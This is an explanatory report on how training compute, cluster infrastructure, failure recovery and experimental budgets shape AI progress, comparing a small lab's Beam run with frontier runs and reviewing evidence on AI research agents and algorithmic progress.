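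Poor tuning can also make an advantage appear to grow when it doesn't. When Chen and colleagues used the same settings at every size, their new designs looked better relative to the standard transformer than they did after proper tuning. The standard transformer's best learning rate changed the most with size, so fixed settings hurt it the most. A lab that doesn't retune the old design at each size could therefore commit a large training run to a new design whose advantage is much smaller than it looked.

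## How infrastructure turns chips into training compute

A design whose advantage grows with scale only helps a lab that can train at that scale. How much compute a lab can put into one training run depends on four quantities:

C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, and p is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s. The utilization u is the share of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Doubling any one would double the compute if the others stayed the same. But adding chips tends to lower utilization, and much of the engineering behind large runs goes into preventing this.

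### Two runs, factor by factor

Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts each chip's peak at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips averaged 18% of this peak while they were running training steps. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model, a share that Reflection AI calls goodput. Crashes, restarts and repeated work took up most of the rest, and for 1.7 days the team used the cluster for other purposes. Overall utilization was therefore 0.18 × 0.77, or 13.9%, which gives

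C = 6,144 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.139 × (1.89 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about 10% above the 3.3 × 10²⁴ from the 6ND formula, which is good agreement for two methods that start from different data.

The training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of a frontier run. OpenAI said the run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026). The chips are from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

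The run's length and utilization aren't public. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* notes that recent large runs often take up to 90 days. The table assumes 90 days, the same peak speed as Beam's chips, and 30% utilization.

| Factor | Beam | Run with 100,000 chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 | 100,000 | 16.3 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
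| Utilization | 13.9% | 30% (assumed) | 2.2 |
| Days | 21.9 | 90 (assumed) | 4.1 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 145 |

The result is close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, but it's only a rough guide to Astra. Training for 60 to 120 days at 15–40% utilization would take between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In this comparison, the number of chips accounts for only a little over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Reflection AI could have cut the gap by a factor of four by training for 90 days on the same cluster, but that would have cost about four times as much and delayed the release.

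### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. During training, the chips have to store the parameters, a more precise copy of them, and the optimizer's record of past adjustments. A Beam checkpoint, which is a saved copy of all this, took up 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter. A GB300 has less than 300 gigabytes of memory, so the checkpoint alone would need at least 26 chips.

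Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work.

| Method | What each chip or group gets | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the text in each step | Gradients (the calculated adjustments), once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every large matrix | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | The output of one group's last layer |
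| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to and from the experts |
| Context parallelism | A section of a long text | What attention needs from the other sections |

Tensor and expert parallelism need very fast connections because the chips exchange data in the middle of the calculation. In Beam's cluster, each rack has 72 chips, and every chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack. The limit between racks is 50 gigabytes a second, an eighteenth of that. Reflection AI therefore kept these exchanges inside racks. It used 64 chips in each rack for pretraining and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important work until they were needed.

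Distance matters even more in clusters of 100,000 chips, which spread over several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cluster at Meta. The delay between racks in one zone of a building is 7 times as long as the delay within a rack. It is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore trains 10 to 20 complete copies of the model in parallel. Each copy, or replica, runs on thousands of chips in one building, and only gradients travel between buildings.

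A chip that is waiting for data does no useful arithmetic, so minor software problems can waste a lot of compute. Reflection AI found that a routine normalization step took up so much of each chip that the communication software couldn't run alongside it. Switching to a different version of the calculation shortened each training step by 10%. Collecting statistics from all 6,144 chips took about 15 seconds, while a step of 50 million tokens needs about 2.5 seconds of calculation at Beam's normal speed. The engineers cut the collection time to about one second and ran it every ten steps. Even after such fixes, utilization during undisturbed training was only 21%.

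The amount of text in each step, the batch size, also limits how many chips a lab can use. Dividing 50 million tokens among 6,144 chips gives each about 8,100, but dividing them among 100,000 chips gives each only 500. With so little work per chip, communication takes up more of the time. A lab can enlarge the batch, but the gradient is an average over the batch, and once that average is accurate, more text barely improves it. Kaplan and colleagues used an approximate rule for this in their 2020 study:

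steps needed = S (1 + B*/B)

tokens needed = T (1 + B/B*)

At the critical batch size, training to a given loss takes twice the smallest possible number of steps and twice the smallest possible number of tokens. Doubling the batch size from there cuts the number of steps by 25% but requires 50% more tokens. A lab that doubles its chips to do this, with the same time per step, finishes only 1.33 times as fast. The critical batch size rises as the loss falls, so large labs can make use of larger batches as their models improve.

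### Failures and restarts

Most large training jobs are synchronous, meaning that every chip has to finish its part of a step before the next step can begin. One broken chip therefore stops the whole job until the software finds a replacement, reconnects the chips and returns to the last checkpoint.

If failures come every f minutes and each recovery takes r minutes, the share of time left for training is 1 − r/f. Adding chips reduces f, because failures become more frequent, and increases r, because the chips take longer to reconnect. At Meta, setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 chips, failures come every 18 minutes and recovery takes 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

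| Method of recovery | Chips | Share of time spent training | Equivalent number of uninterrupted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart everything | 32,000 | about 96% | 31,000 |
| Restart everything | 100,000 | 44% | 44,000 |
| Restart one replica | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 |

With ordinary restarts, about three times as many chips would have given Meta only 1.4 times as much useful compute.

The estimate of 18 minutes looks plausible for a new cluster. Beam's pretraining needed 103 recoveries in about 20 days, or one every 4.7 hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster with 100,000 chips would need one every 17 minutes. A mature cluster can run longer between failures. Meta's job with 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. If each server held eight chips, that rate would mean a failure about every 50 minutes with 100,000 chips.

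To raise the share from 44% to 80%, Meta changed what happens after a failure:

1. The replica with the broken chip goes offline, and the others carry on training.

2. The software replaces the chip and restarts that replica alone.

3. The restarted replica copies the current state of the model from a healthy one while the others work on the next step.

4. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, and it then receives the same update as the others. All replicas are now identical again.

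This reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3. Meta tested the effect on model quality on only 256 chips and found no significant harm, so the evidence that quality holds up at full scale is indirect.

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving several groups of chips the same pieces of text, so that one group can cover for another. In their simulations of up to 600,000 chips, training took 40–50% less time than with a simpler form of duplication. But their method needs two to three times as much computation as training without duplicates.

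Recovering from a restart can take much longer than the stall itself. Beam's software took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step, then another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it fully recovered. A job that recovered this slowly and crashed every 17 minutes would never reach full speed.

Small clusters don't guarantee reliable training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a job with 9,600 chips was training for 97% of the time over three months. Beam used fewer chips, but its goodput was 77%. Beam's newer hardware and several power failures probably explain part of the difference. Reflection AI improved goodput quickly, reaching 92% for the final fifth of the steps after a batch of fixes. This suggests that experience with large runs is a valuable part of a lab's infrastructure.

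### Reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips

Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips, which used about 2.2 times as much chip time as pretraining. For every chip that updated the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others ran it to attempt tasks. The run produced more than 100 million attempts.

This work is easier to spread out than pretraining. The chips that generate attempts don't exchange gradients, so the software can replace one group without stopping the rest. Only about 16% of the failures affected the part that updates the model and forced the whole job to restart. Many tasks also needed an isolated computer where the model could run programs, and Reflection AI provided these from more than 20 clusters in four regions. This equipment is easier for a lab to rent because it doesn't all have to be in one building.

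### Engineering that counts as compute

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips and a utilization of 40%. It buys another 10,000, but the larger cluster has more communication problems, and utilization drops to 30%. Useful compute grows by a factor of only 1.5. The engineers then spend months on the software and get utilization back to 40%, which brings useful compute to double the original amount. From the outside, it looks as if the lab just bought twice as many chips. The engineers' work raised useful compute by a third, but this doesn't appear as algorithmic progress, because the model still needs the same number of FLOP to reach the same loss.

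*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a similar example to argue that some estimates of algorithmic progress count this work twice. If a lab lists the recovery from 30% to 40% as a compute multiplier of 1.33 and also multiplies by its growth in compute, it includes the same gain in both numbers. Amodei's multipliers may have this problem because they include better use of hardware.

Low-precision arithmetic causes a similar difficulty. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 roughly doubles a chip's peak speed and halves the data it has to move. Reflection AI mostly used 16 bits for Beam's pretraining, with 32 bits for sensitive parts such as routing tokens to experts. If a lab changes its recipe so that training works in 8 bits, outsiders will probably attribute the gain to faster hardware. They can also miss the gain altogether. Epoch AI, for example, generally assumes 16-bit speeds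 when it doesn't know the format.

Utilization can't exceed 100%, so these gains are limited, but a small lab may still have a lot to gain. If Reflection AI had reached 30% utilization during training steps and matched ByteDance by spending 97% of the time training, the same chips would have delivered 2.1 times as much compute in the same number of days. That would be worth more than most of the single design changes researchers have measured.

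### Why training compute has grown

Epoch AI has separated the growth in training compute into three of the four factors. It fitted an exponential trend to each of the three, using the 63 models released since 2018 whose training runs were among the ten largest at the time.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
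| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74–4.62 | |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The three rates multiply to only 3.6, partly because Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model. Epoch AI found that the number of chips mattered more among the five largest runs at any time, with a share of 48%. Utilization rose by perhaps 10% a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had usable data. Roughly constant utilization over years of rapid growth is consistent with engineers working hard to keep it from falling.

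Epoch AI reports somewhat faster growth for frontier language models, whose training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. It also finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, each dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the overall figure. Every lab benefits from cheaper performance, but most of the growth came from higher spending, which a small lab may not be able to match.

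Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but that may soon stop. Epoch AI estimates that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a lab would probably do better to start later with better chips and training methods. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless labs added chips faster.

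### How far apart budgets are in late 2026

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. *Largest AI Data Center*, a summary of Epoch AI's data, estimates that the capacity of the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.1.

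*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates for the whole Memphis campus: 670,000 chips, 1.29 gigawatts of power for the computing equipment and $48.7 billion of capital, or about 1.9 kilowatts and $73,000 per chip. At those averages, a cluster with as many chips as Beam's would need about 12 megawatts and $450 million, and one with 100,000 chips would need 190 megawatts and $7.3 billion. A small lab's cluster can fit into part of an existing building, so the lab doesn't have to wait two years for a new site.

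Labs can rent chips instead of owning them, and even the largest labs do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million, but owned very few of them. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five labs in the estimate, at about 600,000. Reflection AI's 10,500 GB300s are equivalent to roughly 24,000 H100s in 16-bit speed, so OpenAI's fleet was about 70 times as large and SpaceXAI's about 26 times. The gap to OpenAI has probably grown, because OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

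A lab can't put its whole fleet of chips into one training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, one expert says tying up half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needs them to serve users and run experiments. The 100,000 chips behind Astra were equivalent to only about 13% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A larger fleet doesn't always lead to a larger run, as Epoch AI describes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

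Large sites could support much larger runs than any known so far. Training one model on all of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 30% utilization would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Beam's pretraining compute. OpenAI's next run may also be larger, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online.

The known runs of smaller developers are far below this level. One of the newest belongs to Marin, an open research project that started at Stanford. Training its model, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Lori Huang donated the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Before the run finished, the project published a forecast of how well the model would predict text, based on runs 300 times smaller.

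| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Magic's largest run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 307 |
| Marin | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 201 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 169 |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 152 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 52 |

If the rival had used 10²⁶ FLOP, at least as much as most of Anthropic's 2026 models, these gaps would be five times smaller, ranging from 10 to 61. An exceptional recipe might close a gap at the lower end of that range.

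The gaps depend more on money than on a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs. A small lab that raised enough money could therefore rent a much larger cluster, at least until the top labs take up more of the supply. It would also have to learn to keep that cluster working.

### Designs that make larger runs possible

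As Patel and Han argued, some designs are valuable mainly because they let a lab use more compute, so better design and better infrastructure aren't always alternatives. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) goes further and calls this the main purpose of architecture research. The essay is a practitioner's view without measurements, but many of its examples have clear mechanisms.

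The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. In a network without it, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, so the layers' effects multiply. After 100 layers, a signal that grew 10% at each layer would be almost 14,000 times as strong, while one that shrank 10% at each layer would have less than 0.003% of its original strength. Adding the layers' outputs slows this growth or decay enough to make deep networks trainable.

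The transformer also suits modern chips better than the LSTM. An LSTM has to process a text one token at a time, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps many chips busy. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs by FLOP, so their multipliers leave out this advantage. Measured by training time, the switch to transformers was probably worth even more than they estimated.

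Attention creates a different obstacle because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text 250 times as long needs about 62,500 times as many comparisons. Sparse attention reduces the computation by using a small component, which takes little compute, to choose which earlier tokens receive full attention. That component usually still has to check all the earlier tokens, so the computation grows as quickly with text length as before, but from a much lower level. FlashAttention saves time by performing the same calculation as standard attention in small blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory, which made some training setups three times as fast.

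Other designs reduce how much stored information a model has to read for each token it generates. Chips can calculate much faster than they can read from memory, so this reading often limits how fast they generate text. These designs have become more valuable with reinforcement learning, during which about 80% of Beam's chips were generating text.

Stability fixes are the hardest of these designs to value with small experiments. Attention compares tokens through lists of numbers called queries and keys. In large models, the resulting scores can grow too large for low-precision formats to represent, and the loss suddenly jumps. QK norm prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys before they are compared. According to the essay, it has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones. A small ablation would therefore give it a compute multiplier of about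 1.

Infrastructure can also determine a model's design. Early versions of Beam had attention heads (the units of an attention layer) of size 256. When Reflection AI moved to its new chips, it found that the latest FlashAttention software gave incorrect results at that size. It switched to 128, which the software supported better, and saw no loss of quality.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the same site, lists what has to work before more compute helps: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimizer and the infrastructure. It argues that infrastructure is now often the hardest part, because researchers have already done most of the work on the others. Much of that earlier work is public, so a small lab that gets more chips can use the residual stream, QK norm and FlashAttention without discovering them. Finding the next such technique is harder for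 a small lab, because the problem the technique solves may appear only in runs the lab can't afford.

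## The compute needed to find and test improvements

Labs use compute for experiments as well as for final training runs, because most ideas fail and some that help small models do nothing for large ones. A small lab may therefore be at a disadvantage both in training models and in finding the better designs that could make up for its smaller training runs. The evidence for the second disadvantage is more mixed.

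### Testing a change on a ladder of models

Reflection AI tested each proposed change to Beam's pretraining on a "ladder" of increasingly large models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the method:

1. Train the current recipe, the baseline, at each size, with the same number of tokens per active parameter.

2. Fit a curve of the form L = E + K C^(-g) to the baseline's losses.

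3. Train models with the proposed change at the same sizes.

4. At each size, use the curve to calculate the change's compute multiplier, which Reflection AI calls compute efficiency.

5. Accept the change if the multiplier is reliably above one across the sizes and the change doesn't harm stability or benchmark scores.

Reflection AI treated differences of 5% or less as noise. It also learned little from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

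Suppose the baseline follows the published Chinchilla constants. At 10²² FLOP its loss is 2.139, of which 0.449 is reducible. A changed model reaches 2.126, of which 0.436 is reducible. The multiplier is (0.449/0.436)^6.5, or about 1.2. The table shows three hypothetical changes, with the multiplier in brackets after each loss.

| | Test at 10²¹ FLOP | Test at 10²² FLOP | Test at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
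| Baseline | 2.329 | 2.139 | 2.005 |
| Change A | 2.311 (1.20) | 2.126 (1.20) | 1.996 (1.20) |
| Change B | 2.290 (1.50) | 2.126 (1.20) | 2.005 (1.00) |
| Change C | 2.345 (0.85) | 2.137 (1.02) | 1.996 (1.22) |

A lab that can run all three tests would accept A, reject B and look further into C. A lab that has to stop at 10²² FLOP would probably accept B and reject C. If the trends continue, both decisions would be wrong, because at 10²⁴ FLOP B would have a multiplier of about 0.8 and C about 1.5.

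The lab could try to extrapolate C's improvement from the two smaller tests, but real trends are usually harder to see. In 2026, researchers reported gains that grew by only 10–15% for each tenfold increase in compute, which is not much more than the noise. At 10²² FLOP, a 5% change in the multiplier corresponds to a loss difference of 0.003. Some benefits, such as the stability that QK norm gives large models, hardly show up in small ones.

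Large tests take a lot of compute because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. At Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, one test with 6 billion active parameters takes about a fifteenth of the compute of the final run. Reflection AI therefore tested most changes on smaller models, then periodically combined many of the changes and trained the next-largest size, which also showed whether their gains overlapped. If xAI spent a fifteenth of Grok 4's training compute on one test, that test would use ten times as much compute as Beam's entire pretraining.

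A gain that appears only at scales beyond a small lab's largest training run wouldn't help that lab. The lab loses out when a gain appears at a scale between its largest test and its final run, or when a rival finds a design that works only at the rival's larger scale.

Small tests also have to match the conditions of the large run. Larger models and longer training both need a lower learning rate, so Reflection AI fitted a formula for the best rate from many trials at the smaller sizes. It also cut the supply of text in proportion to the length of each test. Beam was trained on its code data 2.3 times over on average, but a small model drawing on all of that data would repeat almost none of it. Tests with the full supply would therefore miss the harm from repetition and make strict filtering look better than it is.

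Even with these precautions, the best setting can change with scale. Reflection AI divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers and tested how many to keep. The best choice was the top three at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest scale tested. For the final run, the lab guessed that the trend would continue and kept the top nine. The method as a whole worked well, since Beam's final loss matched the forecast from the ladder.

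### What published innovations cost

Many important ideas came from experiments that a small lab could run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used by the experiments in the original paper and noted the total speed of the hardware they ran on.

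| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Beam's pretraining compute as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 83,000 |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 5,900 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 5,300 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.1 × 10²³ | 31 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | 28 |
| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9 |

Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took the most compute to develop of the 36 innovations. Nine innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures across chips to save memory, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s to develop.

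About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms.

However, the compute needed per innovation is growing. Excluding the nine innovations with negligible training, it rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, almost a third of Beam's pretraining compute. A lab of that size could then test very few such ideas. The largest labs would have less trouble, because frontier training compute has grown about twice as fast as the compute per innovation.

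Barnett's figures probably understate the compute needed for discovery. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, later papers that tested it at larger scale, and the closed labs' secret discoveries. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to limit their use of it, so they could perhaps have made the same discoveries with less.

### How large labs divide their compute

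Large labs rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments, but final training runs seem to take a small share of research and development compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only a minority of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models.

Similarly, if GPT-6 Astra's training run occupied 13% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet for 90 days, it used only about 3% of what that fleet could do in a year. Not all of the rest is available for experiments, since OpenAI also has to serve its users and do post-training.

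If OpenAI and Reflection AI used the same share of their chips for experiments, OpenAI would have about 70 times as much experimental compute. It could run more tests at each size and much larger tests. The benefit is probably less than 70-fold, because researchers try the most promising ideas first and different teams often test the same ideas.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how much people can achieve with small experiments. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

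Most of this speedup came from ideas that already existed. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of about 6.7, adaptations of earlier ideas for about 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for about 1.6. The split is rough, since it depends on judgments about how original each change was. A small lab that used the whole collection wouldn't have a multiplier of 31 over a modern rival, because the rival would already use many of the same techniques.

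The contest has nevertheless produced some original work at very low cost. The Muon optimizer came from one of the first records. Two of the most prolific contributors, who set 25 records between them, each spent $3,000–4,000 on chips. One of them considered ideas, rather than compute, to be the bottleneck. Much of their work was on ideas that failed.

Only some of the gains are known to transfer to large models. Muon's is one, since Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2. The accumulated changes also helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost as much as the small one. But the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of them are unlikely to scale. Contestants can also tune their settings for one model size and one target loss, and those settings may not help anyone else. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that a small team can find a valuable idea, but weak evidence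 that the team can tell which of its ideas will matter at frontier scale.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents now run many experiments, which could help a small lab if the agents get more out of each chip. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model on one H100, so that differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining text and fine-tuning models, and each attempt has 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

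Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model's average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their results after the full 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching good results sooner.

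The figure of 2.3 applies to experimental compute, so it doesn't multiply the effective compute of a final training run. The experiments were also small. At 30% utilization, 40 hours on an H100 is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly what the experiments in the original transformer paper used. All the tasks had a clear score that the agents could check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant.

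None of the 540 model submissions examined contained a component entirely new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this may partly reflect the kind of task and the short time limit. About 8% of the experts' submissions changed the structure of an existing technique, and the rest combined or tuned known techniques.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gave 18 models much more time, up to about eight days per run, on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and focuses on the optimizer. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The baseline took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap.

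The models mostly found similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new. The strongest models did better because they ran better experiments. They repeated tests that gave borderline results, kept small gains until they could check them, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would scale.

Agents have found smaller improvements when people had already done most of the optimizing. In autonomous runs that started from the speedrun's 78th record and cost up to $10,000 each, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. Each speedup is comparable to one or two human contributions.

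Inventing a new method has been harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that they hadn't seen. The method trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Recent frontier models achieved at best 15% of the method's gain, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how often models would fail on others.

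Agents can also save people's time without replacing them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

AI research agents probably don't change the balance between labs much by themselves. If a small lab and its rival both use an agent that doubles the value of their experiments, the ratio between the value of one lab's experiments and the other's stays the same. A developer of leading models can also use its new agents before anyone else. A small lab benefits more if it has plenty of chips for experiments but few researchers, because agents are much cheaper than experts.

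### The dispute over experimental compute

Researchers disagree about whether AI agents could keep speeding up AI research without more chips. Some argue that experiments are the bottleneck, because a lab with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for the same chips, and it couldn't learn how a design behaves at large scale without training large models. Others argue that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more informative ones, stop failing ones early and predict some results without running anything.

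The disagreement is about how far research labor can replace compute. If progress depends on the square root of the product of labor and compute, 100 times as much labor has the same effect as ten times as much of both. If research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, the additional labor has no effect without more compute.

Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to a 2026 economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, more capable AI helps research only by doing more work per unit of the compute that runs the AI researchers. For algorithmic progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, would have to raise research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises it by about 9%.

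Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better experiments. In their tests, efficiency has recently doubled every 4.6 points on the index, so each point is equivalent to 16% more experimental compute. In a fully automated lab, this would make progress self-sustaining if the model's return to researcher quality were above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above the threshold.

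A second forecast, the AI Futures Model, already assumed that AI's skill at choosing experiments would double with about every 8 points. If it doubles every 4.6 points instead, the share of simulations in which better research choices alone keep progress accelerating rises from 51% to 88%.

There is also some direct evidence on whether labor can replace compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, while the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results. They have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing the previous experiment's score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

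Jaffe and Sherburn describe their forecasts as naive extrapolations. They assume that the trend on a single H100 also holds for frontier research, where experiments are much larger and run in parallel. Reflection AI's experience is a reason to doubt this assumption, since the company learned little from its smallest models about which changes would help.

The result also depends on how a lab spends its money. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of Cunningham and colleagues' range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. In most of the autonomous speedruns that cost up to $10,000, experiments took 70–90% of the money, partly because the agents used their chips inefficiently.

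## How much of past progress came from compute

Controlled experiments can measure the effect of a single change, but developers usually changed their methods, data and compute together. To estimate how much each contributed to past progress, researchers fit formulas to historical records of models. In most of these studies, compute accounts for more of the progress than better methods do, but its estimated share depends heavily on the assumptions.

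### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 models they had the loss on a standard test text, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the publication date. They added the date to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A/N^a) e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

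Y is the publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. As before, a and b set how quickly the loss falls with more parameters and more text. The new coefficients, p and q, set how quickly each term shrinks over time when model size and the amount of text stay the same. They stand for better methods, including better data.

Better methods then have the same effect as doubling the training text every (b/q) ln 2 years. With the fitted b of about 0.04, methods that shrink the data term by only 4% a year are equivalent to doubling the text every eight months. The estimated rate of progress is therefore very sensitive to errors in b. The size term works the same way, and because C = 6ND, the growth rates for parameters and text add up to the growth rate for compute.

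By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference. If the central trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000. Training compute grew about a millionfold over that period, and that increase accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

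Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the drop in loss between particular pairs of models. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and more text accounted for 60–95% of the improvement. Better methods contributed 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The researchers found no sign that methods were improving more slowly, so they think the methods' share fell because compute started growing faster.

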